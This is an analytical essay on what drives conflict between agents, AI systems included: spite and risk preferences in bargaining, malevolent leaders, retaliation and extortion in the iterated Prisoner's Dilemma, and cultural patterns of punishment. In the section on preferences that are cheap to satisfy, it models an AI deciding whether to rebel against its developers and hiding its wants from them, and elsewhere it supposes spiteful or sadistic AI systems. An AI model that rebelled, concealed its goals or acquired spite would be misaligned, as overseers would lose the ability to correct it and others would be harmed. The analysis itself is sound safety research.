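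### What spite does to the bargaining range

Suppose A subtracts s times B's payoff from its own, so that A values a loss of 1 to B as much as a gain of s to itself. Fighting is still worth 30 to each side in resources, so A now values it at 30 − 30s. A settlement that gives A a share x leaves B with 100 − x, and A values it at x − s(100 − x). A therefore prefers the settlement to fighting only if x is greater than (30 + 70s)/(1 + s).

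With s = 0.5, that minimum is about 43.3 instead of 30. If B is equally spiteful, B needs 43.3 too, so A can get at most 56.7. The bargaining range shrinks from 40 to 13.3. In general its width is 40(1 − s)/(1 + s), which reaches zero at s = 1, when each side cares only about the difference between their payoffs. A war that costs both of them 20 then seems no worse to either than an even split.

When only A is spiteful, the width is 40/(1 + s), which gets small as s grows but never quite reaches zero.

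| Strength of spite (s) | Width if both are spiteful | Width if only A is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |

Vengefulness works like a value of s that is zero until the agent believes somebody has wronged it. The range between two vengeful agents might start at 40 and shrink to 13.3 after each blames the other for an incident.

The same formula can describe concern for status, since an agent A that wants to be ahead of B also gains when B loses. But if A wants only rank, a title or a public apology might satisfy it with little harm to B, whereas a spiteful A wouldn't value an apology that did B no harm.

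Spite can cause fights even when many settlements are still possible. In the earlier example of private information, A could safely offer B 45 or gamble on offering 10, which only a weak B would accept. A gambled if it thought the chance that B was weak was above 42%. If A is spiteful with s = 0.5, that threshold falls to 32%. A now gains more from a successful gamble, because it also values leaving B with 10 instead of 45. A loses the same amount as before from a failed gamble, because a tough B gets 45 on average whether it fights or takes the safe offer.

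Spite can also make fights crueller. Suppose A could use a weapon that lowers its own payoff by an extra 5 and B's by an extra 30. If A cared only about its own payoff, it wouldn't use the weapon. With s = 0.5, A values B's extra loss at 15, so it will. A fight then leaves B with nothing on average, so B would accept almost any settlement. The bargaining range now runs from 50 to 100 for A's share, which is wider than the original 40. A spiteful agent with a cruel enough weapon could therefore have fewer but much worse fights. It also doesn't need to commit to its threat in advance, because everybody can see that it would want to use the weapon.

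### What a taste for risk does

Suppose neither side is spiteful, but each values a payoff of x at (x + 20)². Squaring makes large payoffs count disproportionately, and adding 20 gives the worst result, losing both the war and the 20 spent fighting it, a value of zero. Winning the war leaves A with 80, which it values at 100² = 10,000, and losing leaves it with −20, which it values at 0. The average is 5,000. A guaranteed share would have to be about 50.7 to match that, since (50.7 + 20)² ≈ 5,000.

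B needs 50.7 as well, and together they need more than the 100 available. No division of the resource satisfies both.

A and B could still avoid war by tossing a coin for the whole resource. The winner would get 100 instead of 80 and the loser 0 instead of −20, so both prefer the toss to war, and each values it at 7,400. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, as with the holy site that only one side can hold. A taste for risk therefore turns an easy dispute into a commitment problem. Agents that can bind themselves to a lottery could solve it, but a coin toss wouldn't help two spiteful agents with s = 1, because they value it no more than war.

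Risk aversion has the opposite effect. If A and B each value a payoff of x at √(x + 20), each will accept anything above 5, so the bargaining range is 90 wide. Making AI systems risk-averse might prevent many fights between them. It would also make them easier to exploit, because a rival that knew A would settle for 5 might offer it only 6.

Having little to lose more directly raises the minimum an agent will accept. A can lose 20 in the war only if it has 20 that the war could destroy. If it has only 5, fighting is worth 45 to A, and the range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 40 to 25.

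### How common are these preferences in people?

Psychologists call four traits the "Dark Tetrad": Machiavellianism (manipulating people and ignoring morality to get ahead), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. The traits overlap so much that Moshagen and colleagues (2018) proposed a general dark factor behind them, similar to the general factor of intelligence behind different test scores. Spitefulness belongs to the same cluster. In their sample of 1,261 people, it correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism.

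Generalised spite seems to be rare. Watson and colleagues recruited 346 people online to earn points worth money in a short game. Each person could then spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times the amount spent. The partner was really a program and could not respond. Only 8.4% paid to lower their partner's score, while 66.5% paid to raise it and 25.1% did nothing.

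The researchers had expected 10% to 40% of participants to be spiteful, because earlier experiments had found similar rates. They suspect those rates were too high, because many of the experiments let people do harm for free, or let them choose only between harming and doing nothing, which may have led bored participants to choose harm. The true rate may be even lower than 8.4%. Only 16 of the 29 participants counted as spiteful answered a question about what they had done, and seven of those 16 got it wrong, perhaps because they had misunderstood the game or were embarrassed.

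However, the setting was friendly, with stakes under a dollar and instructions that called the other person a "partner". Watson and colleagues note that experiments with competition or scarce resources have found more spite, and that people direct it at high earners, especially those who may have got rich by luck or cheating. A dispute between rivals is more like those experiments than this one.

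Other kinds of spite are more common. Macé and colleagues describe the wish to punish wrongdoers as ubiquitous, and think that preferences for harming outsiders played a large part in historical genocides and war crimes. Mistakes can also make people behave as if they were spiteful. Negotiators often overestimate how much the other side's interests conflict with their own, and so turn down deals that would have benefited both.

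Deterrence may be among the least influential motives for revenge, according to a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand that Macé and colleagues quote, even though it is the usual explanation for why people evolved a taste for revenge. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it fits the original wrong than to whether it will prevent another. In economic games, they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe than others. People do cite deterrence when asked to justify their revenge, but there is evidence that they think of this reason afterwards.

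These findings concern motives, so they don't show that revenge fails to deter. Someone who took revenge only when it benefited them could be cheated safely whenever it didn't, so an angry person who never weighs the benefits may deter better. But the findings do suggest that the desire for revenge doesn't reliably end once revenge has served as a deterrent. Macé and colleagues mention belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment. Continuing that torment after everyone it might have deterred is gone can't improve deterrence.

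### Malevolent people in power

A rare preference can still do great harm if those who have it end up in charge. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that this happens often. It uses "malevolent" for people with at least some strongly elevated dark traits, and its main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

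People with these traits may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians strongly desire power. Once in power, they could make several routes to an s-risk more likely. People who score high on the first three dark traits are more likely to use threats of punishment at work, and psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking. American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Althaus and Baumann conclude that conflicts involving malevolent people are significantly more likely to escalate. They also point out that death ended the rule of Stalin and Mao, but a future dictator with loyal AI systems and an uploaded mind might rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him. Intent alignment would not prevent this, because an AI aligned with a sadist's intentions would carry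 them out.

Althaus and Baumann raise most of the argument's weaknesses themselves. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook it in those who did good. Power tends to corrupt, so some leaders may have become malevolent after they gained it. Political instability favours people willing to murder their rivals, and it also causes atrocities by itself. Ideologies such as fascism have plausibly mattered much more than anybody's personality. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to war and the other broad dangers fairly weak, and say they are only somewhat confident in the connection.

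They answer that personality matters even when ideology stays the same. Khrushchev and Gorbachev shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm. That is a fair point, but the comparison doesn't isolate personality, because both men also governed later and in different circumstances. Psychopathy strongly predicts murder, including planned murder, and it would be odd if it made no difference to murder on a larger scale. It seems reasonable to believe that a malevolent leader makes atrocities more likely, even if most atrocities don't need one.

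Keeping malevolent people out of power is harder. Althaus and Baumann would like to screen candidates for the most powerful positions with tests of malevolence that a clever liar can't cheat. But researchers have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, who probably differ from those with enough self-control to avoid getting caught. A government could also misuse such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths. And even a good test would wrongly flag many people if few candidates are malevolent. If one candidate in 100 is malevolent, and the test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else, about 85% of the people it flags would not be malevolent.

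In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours classes the problem as "sometimes recommended". It thinks work on this could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

### Would a less spiteful AI get worse deals?

If spite makes conflict likelier and crueller, it seems developers should try to keep it out of AI systems. Macé and colleagues favour this, partly because agents generally try to preserve their preferences, so an AI that starts without spite may stay that way even if its developers fail to align it in other respects. They add that spite could prevent AI systems that share human values from allying to deter those that don't.

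The main objection is that spite is useful to whoever has it. Suppose A and B know each other's preferences and always settle in the middle of the bargaining range. If neither is spiteful, they get 50 each. If only A is spiteful, with s = 0.5, the range for A's share runs from 43.3 to 70, so A gets 56.7 and B gets 43.3. If both are equally spiteful, they again get 50 each.

A therefore gets 6.7 more by being spiteful, whether or not B is, and the same is true for B. When both are spiteful, the gains cancel out and the bargaining range shrinks to a third of its original size. The same pressure could operate during AI training, which is one way spite might arise. A developer that removed spite from its own AI would give up 6.7 to any rival that noticed. This would be a loss for humanity if the rival's AI were misaligned and the developer's shared human values.

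Macé and colleagues reply that the rival has to notice how spiteful our AI is and act on it. The rival may not have the information to tell. Or it may have made its commitments before it learned anything about our AI, in which case changing our AI's preferences won't change the rival's demands. They also expect efforts against spite to matter most if alignment fails. The AI that gets the worse deal would then be a misaligned one, whose losses needn't trouble us. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

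The reply about information is strong for opaque systems but weaker for the transparent ones that Clifton hopes will avoid war by inspecting each other. If A can verify that B is weak, it can probably also verify that B is not spiteful. But transparency would also remove much of the private information that causes fights, so the objection is strongest where conflict is already less likely.

Spite may keep an AI from losing some resources in a bargain, but it may also lead the AI to torture somebody. For anyone worried mainly about s-risks, losing 6.7 units out of 100 matters little by comparison, unless the extra share goes to an agent that will use it for cruelty. An AI could also avoid exploitation without wanting B to lose, by refusing anything below 50 as a matter of policy. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but they admit that it will be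 hard to tell an AI that punishes for good reasons from one that enjoys it, and that nobody has a good test yet.

### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

Developers could try to give AI systems modest preferences as well as removing bad ones. Bostrom's 2014 version of this idea, "value porosity", gives an AI goals that other agents, even very distant ones, could satisfy using very few resources. A more practical version applies to AI systems that pick up unintended preferences during training, such as wanting a high score on each task. If such a preference is easy to satisfy, developers could satisfy it as long as the AI behaves well.

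In the dispute over 100, suppose A values only the first 35 units it receives. If it wins a war it has 80, which is worth no more to it than 35, and if it loses it has −20. The average is 7.5, so A prefers any share above 7.5 to fighting. With an ordinary B, the bargaining range is 62.5 wide. Once A has 35, a war could leave it worse off but not better off.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that might rebel against its developers. Suppose the AI gets everything it wants if the developers keep their promise to satisfy it, or if it rebels and wins, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90% sure that they will keep the promise, it will rebel only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 90%. But if the AI is so ambitious that life under human control is worth only 1% of what it could have by taking over, then with the same trust in its developers it will rebel if it thinks its chance of winning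 is above 0.9%.

The comparison also shows where the proposal could fail. A vastly superhuman AI might be more confident of winning a conflict than of anyone keeping a promise to it. Developers control much of what an AI sees and believes, so the AI has reason to doubt their assurances. They would have to earn its trust by keeping their promises even when it had no way to enforce them. They would also have to find out what the AI wants, which it might not tell them if it expected them to disapprove.

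Mixed motives are a more serious problem. An AI might mostly want high scores but also, to a lesser degree, want power. If developers give it perfect scores unconditionally, its desire for power is the only unsatisfied motive left to guide it. Giving it perfect scores only while it behaves well is safer because it can still lose them. But it might also become lazy if the desire for high scores had kept it working on hard problems.

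A wish that is easy to satisfy can also be easy to threaten. If A cares only that a certain statue stays standing, anyone with a hammer can blackmail it. But if the blackmailer carries out the threat, the statue is broken and nobody suffers. That is far better than if the target cared about suffering and the blackmailer carried out a threat to create it.

Even when an AI's preference is cheap to satisfy, developers would have to check what satisfying it involves. A sadistic AI might ask only for a few thousand simulated minds to torment, and a data centre could run them for less than the AI's other work is worth.

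## Does a readiness to retaliate protect or endanger?

An agent without spite may still have to punish those who cheat it, since otherwise anyone can cheat it safely. But punishment can start a feud, especially if the agent punishes someone by mistake. Game theorists have studied this trade-off mainly through the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet only once will probably both defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3. Players who expect to meet again can retaliate against a defector by defecting in a later round, which lowers the first defector's score.

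A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. A *generous tit-for-tat* player does the same but overlooks some defections at random. A *contrite tit-for-tat* player also tracks who is in the wrong. A player who defects without justification loses its good standing and regains it by cooperating while the other punishes it. A *grim trigger* player cooperates until the other defects once, then defects forever. A *Pavlov* (or "win-stay, lose-shift") player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

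### One mistaken defection

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating when A defects by accident. B defects in the next round while A, copying B's last move, cooperates. They then keep trading places, one getting 5 and the other 0, for an average of 2.5 each, until another accident, which is as likely to leave them both defecting as to restore cooperation. Over a very long game with rare accidents, they spend a quarter of the rounds both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half alternating. That gives each of them an average of (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 a round, instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Making accidents even rarer doesn't help, because each run of retaliation then lasts longer too.

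Two Pavlov players recover quickly. B got 0, so it switches to defecting, while A got 5 and defects again. Now both get 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

Two contrite players also recover, because A accepts one punishment and doesn't retaliate. But this works only if they agree about who was at fault. If A cooperated and B wrongly believes that A defected, B punishes A. A sees the punishment as unprovoked and retaliates, and they end up alternating like two tit-for-tat players, each sure that the other defected first.

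Two grim trigger players never recover. They soon both defect in every round and get 1 each for the rest of the game.

Forgiveness lowers a player's score against an opponent who always defects. A tit-for-tat player loses only the first round and then gets 1 in each round after that. A Pavlov player goes back to cooperating after each round of mutual defection, so, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) points out, it gets 0 in every other round. It averages 0.5 per round, while the defector averages 3, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

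| Rule | Two such players after one mistake | Its average against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Take revenge in turn until another mistake | About 1 | About 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1/3) | Recover after two retaliations on average | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Recover after one retaliation | About 1 | About 1 |
| Pavlov | Recover after one round of mutual defection | 0.5 | 3 |
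| Grim trigger | Never recover | About 1 | About 1 |

One third is the highest rate at which B can forgive defections without letting A gain by cheating. If A defects once and then cooperates again, it gains 2 in the first round. If B forgives with probability x, it retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − x, and A then loses 3. A therefore gains nothing on average as long as 3(1 − x) is at least 2, so x can be at most 1/3. Constant defection sets a looser limit, because it would give A an average of 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x per round, which stays below the 3 from mutual cooperation until x reaches 1/2. The highest safe rate depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5.5 instead of 5, B could forgive only one defection in six.

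### Which rules do well?

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for playing this game. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63, even though word of its success had spread by then. Axelrod thought it won because it was never the first to defect, retaliated promptly, forgave easily, wasn't designed to outscore its partner, and was simple.

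In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program plays like tit-for-tat but has extra steps for escaping from feuds and starts defecting if its partner seems random or hostile. These precautions mattered little in the original tournament, where nobody made mistakes and the average player cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all moves at random, cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues admit that the comparison is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known to expect errors.

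Tit-for-tat also did worse in a larger field, missing the top sixteen in an error-free tournament of 272 programs. Eleven of those sixteen were machine-trained strategies. The winners cooperated with each other but appeared to exploit weaker programs.

Tournaments may slightly favour such behaviour. Oesterheld argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* that when only rank counts, hurting an opponent is worthwhile in itself. He guesses that this matters little in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma, where players have few ways to harm an opponent without losing much themselves, but it could matter in more complex games.

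In an evolutionary simulation, unlike in a tournament, where the field is fixed, successful rules become more common, which changes the opponents each player meets. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund ran such a simulation in 1992, and generous players did well in the end. But according to a report in Discover magazine, harsher players first had to displace the rules that would have beaten them.

A year later, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) simulated mixed populations of rules with some randomness in them, and Pavlov won. They credit its success partly to correcting mistakes and partly to exploiting players who always cooperate. If a Pavlov player accidentally defects against one who never retaliates, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading through the population and attracting defectors.

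Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, disagreed about Pavlov, which they found "not robust". One reason may be that it gives a constant defector 3 points a round. They found that generous tit-for-tat works very well among players who have not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat works even better among players who have, because it restores cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

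Results in newer simulations depend heavily on the error rate and the population. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), the simplest rules, which give a fixed response to the partner's last move, lost the whole cooperative advantage of repeated play with any errors. Fixed rules that also depend on the player's own last move kept the advantage only while errors were rare.

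Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, got more hopeful results in large, varied populations. With 1,000 players, about 1% of whom tried a random new rule in each generation, the population reached the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma he tested. Populations of 100 often got stuck at low payoffs. When cooperation collapsed, it was usually because retaliators had gradually become too lenient. In large populations, a diversity of rules slowed this drift. However, players in his main simulations could make as few as one error in 10,000 moves.

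In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, Brembs (1996) reviewed the earlier literature and concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome. It would therefore be a mistake to build any one of these rules into a powerful agent. The successful rules tend to retaliate and then have some way to stop retaliating.

### Retaliation as extortion

An agent can also use retaliation to take more than a fair share. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found rules that let one player, A, fix the ratio between its gains and those of the other player, B, whatever B does. For example, A can cooperate with a probability of 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only B defected, 7/26 after only A defected, and 0 after both defected. A's average score then exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by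 three times as much as B's does.

If B always defects, both get 1. B does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 while A gets 3.73. A player who adjusts its behaviour to earn more will therefore probably learn to cooperate fully, to A's advantage. If B understands what A is doing, it can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both, and hope that A will offer better terms. But refusing is pointless if A has fixed its rule and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". Tit-for-tat is the fair member of this family of rules, with a ratio of one to one.

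When two such extortioners meet, neither can gain anything above 1, because each one's gain above 1 would have to be three times the other's. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed that extortion is unstable in an evolving population unless extortioners have some way to recognise each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that in reasonably large populations extortion can help cooperation get started, as tit-for-tat does, but doesn't last. It does better in contests between two separate populations, where it benefits whichever evolves more slowly.

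Generosity did better than extortion in direct comparisons. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin reran Axelrod's tournament with the new rules included. According to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), extortionate rules and constant defection won the most individual matches, but a cooperative rule had the highest total score. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin then found that related rules that forgive defectors come to dominate evolving populations.

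People resist extortion too, at least sometimes. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against extortionate or generous programs. The players were biology students in Kiel and Hamburg, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, and played 60 rounds for small sums without knowing what kind of opponent they had. The extortionate programs outscored every human they played, but earned less than the generous ones because people refused to cooperate fully. If a program takes three times its victim's gain, it loses three cents for each cent the victim gives up.

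This resistance may depend on people's hope that their opponent will learn. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the games were longer and people knew they were playing against a computer. They learned to cooperate about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people saw little point in punishing a program that couldn't learn from it.

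### When there may be no next round

Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of meeting again "the shadow of the future", and all of these rules depend on it. If the players know how many rounds there will be, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. If they don't know, whether retaliation deters defection depends on w, the probability of another round. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 now and loses 3w on average later, so retaliation is a deterrent only if w is at least 2/3. The highest forgiveness rate that still deters defection is 1 − 2/(3w), which falls from 33% if another round is certain to 26% if w is 90% and zero if w is 2/3.

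In a catastrophic conflict, a single defection may decide whether there is another round. If agent A's first strike destroys agent B's ability to respond, B's rule for retaliating makes no difference. If B survives and can retaliate, retaliating may no longer improve anyone's behaviour towards B, because the relationship is over. B's readiness to retaliate then works like a one-off threat, which protects B only if A believes it before striking.

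Mistakes also do far more harm when retaliation is devastating. In a tournament, two tit-for-tat players in a feud each lose half a point per round and may have hundreds of rounds in which to recover. Even grim trigger, a bad rule in a noisy tournament, only earns a low score. Suppose instead that B will answer any apparent attack with a devastating strike, and that it has a 1% chance each year of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 39%.

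The players in these games are equally strong, but real opponents often aren't. Retaliation is a poor defence against an opponent who can replace the person retaliating. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* let one member of each group have a partner replaced. Thirteen of the 29 people with this power behaved extortionately. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, whereas both sides averaged 22.1 when the person with the power did not extort.

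D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other in different versions of the game, but succeeded only where extortion was part of an equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts just destroyed cooperation. Competition for rank can make this worse. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, retaliation failed to discipline players who earned a bonus for outdoing their partners. A race for a decisive advantage is more like that situation than like Axelrod's tournaments, where players gained nothing by outscoring a particular opponent.

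### Punishing just enough

The Prisoner's Dilemma also has only one level of defection, while real agents can choose how harshly to retaliate, so they can deter cheating without prolonging feuds.

A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, and its victim loses 3. To deter this, a punishment has to take more than 2 from the cheater, but it doesn't have to match the harm of 3. Suppose each side returns 80% of any harm it suffers. A cheater then loses 2.4, which is more than it gained. If a feud starts by mistake, the replies shrink to 80% of the original harm, then 64%, then 51%, and the total comes to five times the original harm. If each side returns exactly what it suffered, as tit-for-tat players do, the replies never shrink. If each returns 120%, the twentieth reply is 38 times as harmful as the original mistake.

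Always returning two thirds of the harm has the same average effect as forgiving a third of all defections and retaliating fully against the rest, but it avoids any reply at full strength. With catastrophic weapons, this is a much safer form of restraint than retaliating fully two times out of three.

Retaliation can deter cheating without escalating only if cheating hurts the victim more than it benefits the cheater, and if the victim usually notices. Suppose cheating gains the cheater 2 and harms the victim by 3, but the victim detects only 60% of defections. Even if the victim returns the full harm each time it detects cheating, the cheater loses only 1.8 on average, which is less than it gained. To deter cheating, the victim would have to return at least 111% of the harm, and since open retaliation is easier to notice than secret cheating, a feud would then grow. Better monitoring therefore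 catches more cheating and allows milder punishments.

Each side also has to judge harm fairly accurately. If both overestimate the harm they have suffered by 25%, a rule of returning 80% of it becomes a rule of returning 100%, and a feud between them never ends. Agents who might be biased in this way should aim to return less than 80%.

A cap on the size of any single punishment limits the harm that larger errors can cause. Suppose B never inflicts more than 10 units of harm at a time, whatever it believes A has done. If both agents have this limit, a feud between them can't get worse than 10 units per reply even if both overreact, although it may continue at that level. The cap also limits the harm from false alarms. If B wrongly believes in 1% of periods that A has attacked it, a punishment of 10 units causes an average of 0.1 units of accidental harm per period, while a punishment of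 1,000 units causes 10.

With this cap, B no longer deters a rival who would gain 15 by attacking. A cap of 20 would deter that rival, so the right level depends on how much potential attackers could gain, which B may not know. But for opponents who weigh gains against losses, once the expected punishment exceeds anything they could gain, making it more severe doesn't deter them further and only makes accidents worse.

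Agents can also limit the kind of punishment they use. Suppose A threatens, as before, to create minds in pain unless B hands over 20 units of resources. If B retaliated by doing the same, more minds would be in pain, and this wouldn't deter A if A is indifferent to suffering. Taking a little more than 20 units of A's resources would be a better deterrent and wouldn't require hurting anyone else. B could therefore rule out cruel punishments and lose little or no deterrence against such an opponent.

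Proportionate retaliation alone would not settle disputes about who started a fight. The tournaments also do not test graded punishments, since their players could only cooperate or defect, so the case for graded punishments here rests mainly on arithmetic.

A capped punishment is least useful against an opponent so powerful that losing 10 units hardly matters to it. B could raise its cap for that opponent or ask others to help. If five agents each agree to take 10 units from anyone who attacks one of them, the attacker loses 50 and none of the five exceeds its limit. The other four could also check whether the attack really happened.

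## Do cultural attitudes to punishment, honour and revenge change the risk?

Agents may also pick up their habits of retaliation from a culture. *Research to determine what human cultures minimize the risks of major catastrophes*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, conjectures that an AI could become more or less dangerous depending on which human culture it learns from. It distinguishes two kinds of culture, named after strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. People in a tit-for-tat culture try to work out the right behaviour in advance, feel remorse when they get it wrong, and suspect malice when others break a rule. People in a "Pavlovian" culture push at a rule until somebody objects, then stop, and see no moral failing in having tried.

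The proposal tentatively favours a Pavlovian culture over a tit-for-tat one. If punishments are small and routine, failures of cooperation may be frequent but minor, and people will have little reason to develop a fanatical hatred of wrongdoers. In a tit-for-tat culture, cooperation would fail less often, but a failure might end a civilisation. The proposal comes with a warning that all this may be completely wrong.

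The conjecture needs separate evidence that cultures differ in how they punish, that these differences affect how people fight, and that AI systems would inherit them. It also depends on small failures staying small. Suppose a Pavlovian culture has 100 failures a century that cause 1 unit of harm each, and a tit-for-tat culture has one that causes 1,000. The Pavlovian culture then suffers a tenth as much harm. But if each of its small failures has more than a 0.9% chance of escalating into one that causes 1,000 units, it suffers more harm on average.

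The names are also a little misleading, because a tit-for-tat player holds no grudge. If tit-for-tat cultures are dangerous, it is because people in them suspect malice, which isn't part of the tit-for-tat rule.

### Punishment in sixteen cities

The conjecture draws on *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), an experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. Students played in fixed groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group project, which paid each member 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A player always earned more by keeping everything, but each earned 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and only 20 if all four kept everything. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could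 then spend tokens to lower another player's earnings, by three tokens for each one spent. Nobody learned who had punished them.

Players in every city punished those who contributed less than they did, and how harshly they did so varied only modestly between cities. The cities differed much more in *antisocial punishment*, which means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was heavier (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities, the chance to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

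Under the conjecture, Boston, Copenhagen and St. Gallen count as tit-for-tat because students there cooperated from the start and needed only occasional punishment to keep cooperating. Seoul, Melbourne and Chengdu count as Pavlovian because students there supposedly cooperated less at first and reached the same level through punishment. The table gives average contributions out of 20 for these cities and for two that the conjecture leaves out.

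| City | Rule in the conjecture | Without punishment | With punishment | Rank for antisocial punishment (1 = most, 16 = least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Tit-for-tat | 9.3 | 18.0 | 16 |
| Copenhagen | Tit-for-tat | 11.5 | 17.7 | 9 |
| St. Gallen | Tit-for-tat | 10.1 | 16.7 | 13 |
| Seoul | Pavlov | 7.9 | 14.7 | 7 |
| Melbourne | Pavlov | 4.9 | 14.1 | 15 |
| Chengdu | Pavlov | 8.0 | 13.9 | 12 |
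| Nottingham | – | 6.9 | 15.0 | 14 |
| Athens | – | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2 |

Students in the tit-for-tat cities contributed an average of 10.3 tokens without punishment and 17.5 with it. Students in the Pavlovian cities contributed less in both cases, averaging 6.9 and 14.2. Punishment therefore raised contributions by about 7 tokens in both groups, so there is no sign that they responded to it differently. However, these averages include the early rounds, so the Pavlovian cities could have closed some of the gap by the end.

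The cities don't divide neatly by region either. Nottingham fits the supposedly Pavlovian pattern better than Chengdu, and players in Athens contributed less than those in any other city once punishment was allowed. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* instead groups Melbourne and Chengdu with Boston and Zurich, as cities where students quickly took the chance to gain together.

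City averages also can't show which rule people follow. A Pavlov player changes its behaviour after a bad result, and in fifteen of the sixteen cities, low contributors tended to give more after others punished them (significantly so in eleven). The proposal mentions a 1996 experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which 70% of the players used Pavlov-like strategies, though they eventually stopped cooperating with constant defectors. Nobody in these games could cause a disaster, so the results can't show which culture would have worse disasters.

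### How much do cultures differ?

Students are an unusual group, but Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) tested 1,762 adults from fifteen populations, including foragers, herders and city workers, in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*. They played an ultimatum game for a day's local wage, in which rejecting an offer left both sides with nothing. In five of the societies, fewer than 15% of players would reject an offer of 10% of the stake, compared with more than 60% in four others.

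In another game, a bystander could give up a fifth of their own money to punish a player who had shared nothing with another player. About 28% did so among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and the Maragoli of Kenya. But people in every society punished more as offers became less equal. People in societies that punished more also gave more away when nobody could punish them, so a culture's readiness to punish is not a bad sign in itself.

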